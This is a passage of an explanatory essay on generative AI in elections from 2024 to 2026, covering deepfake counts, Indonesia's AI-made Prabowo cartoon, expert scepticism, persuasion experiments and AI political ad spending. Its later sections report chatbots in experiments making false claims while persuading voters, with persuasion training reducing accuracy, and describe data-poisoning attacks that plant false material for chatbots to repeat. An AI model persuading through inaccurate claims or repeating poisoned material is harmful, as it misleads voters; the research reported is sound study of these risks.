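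Fact-checkers also reviewed far more cheap fakes than deepfakes. According to the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, one Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes. In Bangladesh, which voted in January 2024, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. In the US catalogue, the ratio was about seven to one. These ratios cover only what fact-checkers chose to examine, and fact-checkers have no reason to examine a translated speech or a greeting that the candidate approved.

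### Indonesia: a cartoon general and a dead president

Prabowo Subianto won Indonesia's presidential election on 14 February 2024. He is a former special forces general and was once the son-in-law of Suharto, the authoritarian president who ruled for three decades until 1998. The army discharged Prabowo that year over the kidnapping of pro-democracy activists. He has never stood trial, and he denies wider allegations of human rights abuses.

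For Indonesia's 2024 election, Prabowo's campaign gave him a new image. It used Midjourney, an AI image generator, to turn him into a chubby-cheeked cartoon that appeared on billboards, clothing and TikTok. Supporters called him *gemoy*, slang for cute or cuddly, and shared clips of him dancing on stage. Roughly half of the electorate was under 40, and the youngest voters were born after Suharto fell.

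Kapoor and Narayanan gave Indonesia as a case in which AI softened a candidate's image instead of spreading false information. It is hard to dispute that the campaign was trying to do this. Prabowo's share of the vote rose from 44.5% in 2019 to about 58.6%, but a good deal else had changed, so the result doesn't show whether the use of AI worked.

The outgoing president, Joko Widodo, had beaten Prabowo twice, then made him defence minister. By 2024 Widodo had approval ratings above 70% and could not run again. Prabowo chose Widodo's eldest son, Gibran Rakabuming Raka, as his running mate, after the Constitutional Court created an exception to the minimum age that had made Gibran ineligible. Many voters saw the pair as continuity with a popular government. Prabowo also promised free school meals, and his defeated rivals complained that the government had used social aid to help him.

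Widodo's popularity is probably the better explanation of the two. It gave millions of his former voters a direct reason to switch to Prabowo, whom they had rejected in 2019. The cartoon may have made switching easier by giving people who disliked Prabowo's old image a more agreeable one, but his dancing and his more than four years as a minister under Widodo would have helped too. An election result cannot separate these influences. An experiment could have partly separated them, for example by showing some voters the cartoon and others an ordinary photograph, then asking both groups about Prabowo's record and whether they would vote for him.

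Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that an illustrator could have drawn the cartoon. They argued that the effect of propaganda depends less on the technique than on whether a free press can present competing accounts.

In January 2024, a senior figure in Golkar, Suharto's old party and now one of Prabowo's backers, posted a video of Suharto, who died in 2008, urging Indonesians to vote for the party's candidates. The video, openly presented as AI-generated, drew more than four million views on X. Golkar's share of the parliamentary vote rose from about 12% in 2019 to 15%, but the party was also allied with a popular presidential ticket, so the result doesn't show how much the video contributed.

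### Why open fakes escape the counts

Lists of deceptive deepfakes were not meant to include Prabowo's cartoon, which nobody mistook for a photograph and which made no factual claim that a fact-checker could rate false. Kapoor and Narayanan sorted WIRED's cases by intent to deceive, which is a sensible way to study misinformation but leaves out most of what campaigns do to persuade. Political advertising has always relied on music, flattering pictures and repetition, and people can like a candidate more after seeing an advert even when they know it is one.

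Openly artificial content can still be dishonest in some respects. Viewers knew that the Suharto clip was AI-made, but it attributed to a dead man an endorsement he never gave. Modi's dubbed speeches, by contrast, used an artificial voice to deliver what he had actually said.

A message can mislead voters even when the candidate has approved it. A voter who hears a local politician say their name may well think the politician recorded the greeting for them. The call looks harmless to the campaign because the politician approved it, but the voter has still misunderstood who was speaking. Researchers who count only hostile fakes will miss these misunderstandings, even if there are millions of them.

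## Why did many experts conclude that AI's impact was limited, and are they right?

By early 2025, according to Simon and Altay, journalists and experts broadly agreed that generative AI had mattered less in the 2024 elections than expected. They were right that AI caused no large, visible shift in votes. There is less reason to think AI will matter as little in later elections, because campaigns hardly used chatbots to persuade voters in 2024, and experiments have since found that chatbots can persuade them.

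### Who changed their minds

The clearest individual example of an expert changing their mind is Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford. In late 2023 Osborne was criticising "AI minimizers" who denied the risk of deepfakes. On 3 April 2024 Osborne wrote that AI "will be to misinformation what a snowball is to the ocean" and admitted the change, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024).

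India had not started voting by then, and the British, French and American elections were months away, so the results of the year's biggest contests cannot have changed Osborne's mind. The reason given in the post was instead that important-looking people already get others to believe nonsense without AI, which anyone could have argued in 2023.

In July 2024 Marianna Spring, the BBC's disinformation correspondent, concluded that Britain had not had a deepfake election after all. The same month Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that fooling large numbers of voters with deepfakes had proved remarkably hard. Neither statement shows what its author had expected. Simon and Altay quote a better source on expectations, an expert working group whose participants all admitted at their last meeting that they had initially expected generative AI to play a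 bigger role in 2024.

Many of the people who called the impact limited had expected it to be. Tim Hwang, a researcher who had long doubted the threat, arranged a wager in 2018 on whether a significant deepfake would appear by the end of that year. Dan Williams and Keegan McBride, two academics in Britain, were also early critics of the alarm. Simon, McBride and Altay (2024) made the sceptical case that September in *AI's impact on elections is being overblown*, but two of the three had already published a version of it in 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan, whom Simon and Altay cite as part of the consensus, had also been sceptics since 2023.

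The sceptics made a good forecast, but their agreement with it afterwards doesn't show how many other people changed their minds. Nobody appears to have surveyed the same experts before and after 2024. The World Economic Forum's 2025 risk report still listed false information and the adverse outcomes of AI as potentially severe threats over the next two years. Some experts had no need to change their minds because their forecasts were already mixed. Brookings, for example, argued in January 2024 that many fears were overblown but that AI could still do real harm.

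### Relief with a warning attached

In October 2024, before the US vote, Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler concluded in an analysis for the Munich Security Conference that the impact of AI disinformation had so far been negligible. They gave four reasons. New laws and company safeguards had made deception harder, and campaigners worried about their reputations. Polarised voters rarely changed their preferences, whatever they saw. Propagandists could already mislead people by editing real footage, and had little to gain from switching to AI tools that were still imperfect.

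Carr and Köhler acknowledged that the companies' efforts looked piecemeal. The conference had hosted the signing of the industry's main pledge, the AI Elections Accord, so it had some stake in that explanation. Of the four reasons, only voters' firm preferences seem likely to last. AI tools improve, and a campaign may stop worrying about its reputation once its opponents have used AI without consequences. Carr and Köhler therefore expected greater disruption later, particularly from companion chatbots that people come to trust.

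The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, similarly found in *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* that the worst-case scenarios had not come to pass in 2024 and that nobody had identified a quantifiable effect on a result, but it expects the effects to grow. It also states that deepfakes are already eroding public trust, but offers no measurement. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay cite, people who saw deepfakes rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them the content was fake. This lends the claim some support, but it doesn't show whether trust fell across a whole electorate.

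### Simon and Altay's argument

Simon and Altay make the fullest case for scepticism, and it does not depend on counts of deepfakes. They argue that an AI-made message has to get through several stages before it can change a vote, and that AI makes only the first stage, production, much easier.

Once a message is produced, people still have to see it. During a campaign, an AI-made post competes for people's limited time with thousands of others, including entertainment. Most people also get their political news from a few sources they already trust, and those sources have a lot to lose if they are caught publishing a fake. AI can make an image more convincing, but it can't make an unknown account as credible as the BBC. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI content could have more effect where few other messages circulate, which could be the case in many local races.

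The audience must then want what the message offers. Simon and Altay repeat their 2023 argument that demand limits misinformation more than supply does.

Simon and Altay apply this reasoning to Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake recording spread in which the leader of a pro-European party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party lost, and some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake. Simon and Altay quote two researchers, Nadal and Jančárik, who objected that distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling explain both why the clip spread and why the other side won. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a small effect from the clip, since a fake could do the most damage where many people are ready to believe it.

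Even a message that reaches a willing audience may not change how anyone votes. Simon and Altay base this point on field experiments, in which researchers randomly choose which real voters a campaign will contact and compare them with voters it doesn't contact. In 2017 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 such experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They added nine experiments of their own, and the average was again zero. They found effects when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the response immediately, but those effects faded.

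Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) tested a larger amount of advertising. During the 2020 US presidential race, an eight-month, $8.9 million social media campaign tried to turn about two million persuadable voters in five closely contested states against Donald Trump. The 1.7 million people in the treatment group received an average of 754 adverts each. Overall turnout did not change, but it rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though the fall was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

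As a rough estimate, those changes in turnout would have improved Biden's margin by about 6,000 votes across the five states, assuming that the treatment group was split evenly between people leaning towards Trump and Biden and that everyone voted the way they leaned. That took some 1.3 billion adverts and cost roughly $1,500 per vote. However, the trial could not detect anyone who switched from Trump to Biden, because it measured turnout from public records and American ballots are secret.

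Another experiment removed political adverts from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. Allcott and colleagues (2025) found no effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or several other measures. But the experiment removed both parties' adverts at once, so it would also have found no effect if the two sides' adverts had been cancelling each other out. In that case, a new tool that only one side used well could still have made a difference.

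Judging by these studies, a typical AI-made advert or video is unlikely to move many votes, because it shows viewers much the same thing as one made without AI. The studies are weaker evidence about chatbots, which can ask voters what they think and answer their objections.

### What 2024 could not test

Simon and Altay accept that researchers need much better data, and that platforms and AI companies have been reducing access to it. Some of the available figures come from the platforms themselves, such as Meta's report that AI-generated items made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the 2024 elections. The fact-checking organisation Logically Facts reported that AI-generated items made up 1.35% of its 1,695 checks, or about 23 items. Like the News Literacy Project's catalogue, these figures show the number of items, not how many people saw them.

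Simon and Altay reply that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would have shown up in the polls or in turnout, even with poor data. Like CETaS's comparison of results with polls, this argument rules out only a large shift, and they acknowledge that subtler effects remain possible. They and the Brennan Center largely agree about the 2024 results but disagree about what to expect next.

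Campaigns' limited use of AI is a more serious gap in the evidence than the lack of data. Higher Ground Labs, which funds technology for Democratic campaigns, reported after the US election that most teams had used AI to draft emails and social media posts or to manage events. Only a handful had tried it for predictive modelling, large-scale data analysis or engaging voters in real time, usually because one staff member was curious. Many staff did not know how to do more and got little guidance. The report covers only one party in one country. Indian campaigns were more adventurous, using voice-clone calls, but these were mostly standard messages with a name added.

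A November 2025 study found that campaigns were also wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public, PolitiFact reported in June 2026.

Simon and Altay see this caution as evidence that organisations are slow to adopt what technology makes possible. Slow adoption explains 2024 well, but a delayed effect could still be large. Because adoption was slow, that year's elections largely did not test the prediction that AI would persuade voters through tailored messages or conversation.

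Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found in an experiment that political messages GPT-4 tailored to individual readers changed opinions no more, on average, than its generic messages. Studies that ask people how persuasive a message seems report much larger effects than studies that measure opinions afterwards, partly because people rate highly the messages they already agree with. But the readers in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment saw a fixed text and could not reply.

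### Chatbots that argue back

Two large studies of whether chatbots can change people's views through conversation appeared in December 2025, five months after Simon and Altay's essay. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* on an experiment with about 2,300 Americans, run some two months before the 2024 presidential election. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, roughly four times the effect earlier research had found for video adverts. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters.

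Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about ten points. The chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. Some of their claims were false, and in all three countries the chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

The second study, by Kobe Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science*, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Additional training for persuasion increased a model's effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions by as much as 27%. Personalising the arguments added much less. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, depending on the model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

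Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Simon and Altay had made the reassuring suggestion that chatbots persuade by supplying facts, and so might be most effective when the evidence is on their side. Consistent with this, a chatbot in one experiment they cite reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones. The *Science* results, however, suggest that a chatbot can persuade by producing many factual-sounding claims, even when more of them are wrong.

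These results show that AI can shift political views, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence about its effect on elections. A 3.9-point move on a preference scale is not a 3.9% swing in votes, because a strong Trump supporter can come to support him slightly less and still vote for him. Kalla and Broockman had also found that early persuasion fades before election day.

These experiments don't show how many voters a campaign's chatbot would reach, because participants were paid to hold the conversation. Simon and Altay had already noted of earlier chatbot studies that people might not engage in the same way outside an experiment, and might avoid a chatbot they thought was biased. Chen and colleagues (2025), whom they quote, found that AI could match human persuaders when people had to engage with it, but that traditional campaign methods were still much easier to expand. If 1% of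 voters talked to a campaign's chatbot and a net 2% of those changed sides, the margin between two candidates would move by 0.04 points.

That is a good reply to concerns about a campaign chatbot that voters must be persuaded to use, but it doesn't cover the assistants that people already choose to consult. The companies behind these assistants don't need to buy attention, and a slant in the answers could reach a large audience at no extra cost. Simon and Altay think such an attempt would probably be noticed and provoke a backlash, though they admit that a company could try. The audience was still modest when they wrote. The share of people using generative AI to get news had risen from 5% in the six-country survey of 2024 to 7% in the 2025 *Digital News Report*. In August 2026, Hendrix wrote in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people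 were using chatbots to find or create information about elections.

### The elections of 2025 and 2026

More than 100 national elections were scheduled for 2025. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025), CETaS's review of that year, describes AI-enabled financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and disinformation sophisticated enough to make debunking harder. Some political parties' own behaviour made matters worse. The review also describes data-poisoning attacks, in which somebody plants false material for chatbots to absorb and repeat. These attackers don't need to build an audience, because the chatbot already has one, and a search for viral deepfakes would not find such an attack.

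Campaigns in the United States lost much of their caution about using AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, finds adverts made or enhanced with AI by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having staff look for artificial images. By May 2026 it had found 33, with about $20 million spent on them. By 4 September there were at least 164, with just under $80 million spent (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By mid-October the count had reached 220, with at least $137 million spent (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).

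Deck (2026) reported that political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle. That implies they spent no more than about $62,000 in 2024. Closer searching for such ads may explain some of the increase, but probably not much, given its size.

Most of the money paid for showing the adverts. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about the cost of distribution still holds, but an established campaign can afford that cost. The totals include adverts that used AI for only part of their content, so they do not measure deception. But in the September count, 69% of the adverts, accounting for 78% of the spending, carried no disclaimer about AI.

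James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. PolitiFact found that AI-made clips showed him reading aloud posts he had really written on X. Because only the performance was fake, a fact-checker who looked only at the quotations would have found nothing wrong.

In September, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, for the American broadcaster NPR, that nobody yet knew whether the adverts would affect turnout. Javaid (2026) gave a firmer answer at the end of November in another NPR story, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. It opened with Republican strategists saying that campaigns were still learning to use AI and had much left to try. Strategists know what their campaigns did, but their judgement after a defeat cannot replace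 a comparison of voters who saw the adverts with similar voters who did not.

The results don't provide that comparison. Republican candidates and groups paid for most of the AI adverts, and Republicans then lost heavily, while Talarico won. The adverts may have done nothing, put voters off, or saved the party a few points in a bad year. To find out, a campaign could have shown AI adverts in some randomly chosen areas and conventional ones in others, then polled both.

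In a broadcast version of the story, Javaid reported that AI companies had gathered data during the midterms that would help them aim future adverts at very narrow audiences. This repeats the earlier prediction about microtargeting, which now has more money behind it. In experiments so far, tailoring a message has added little to its effect, while letting voters reply has added a good deal more.
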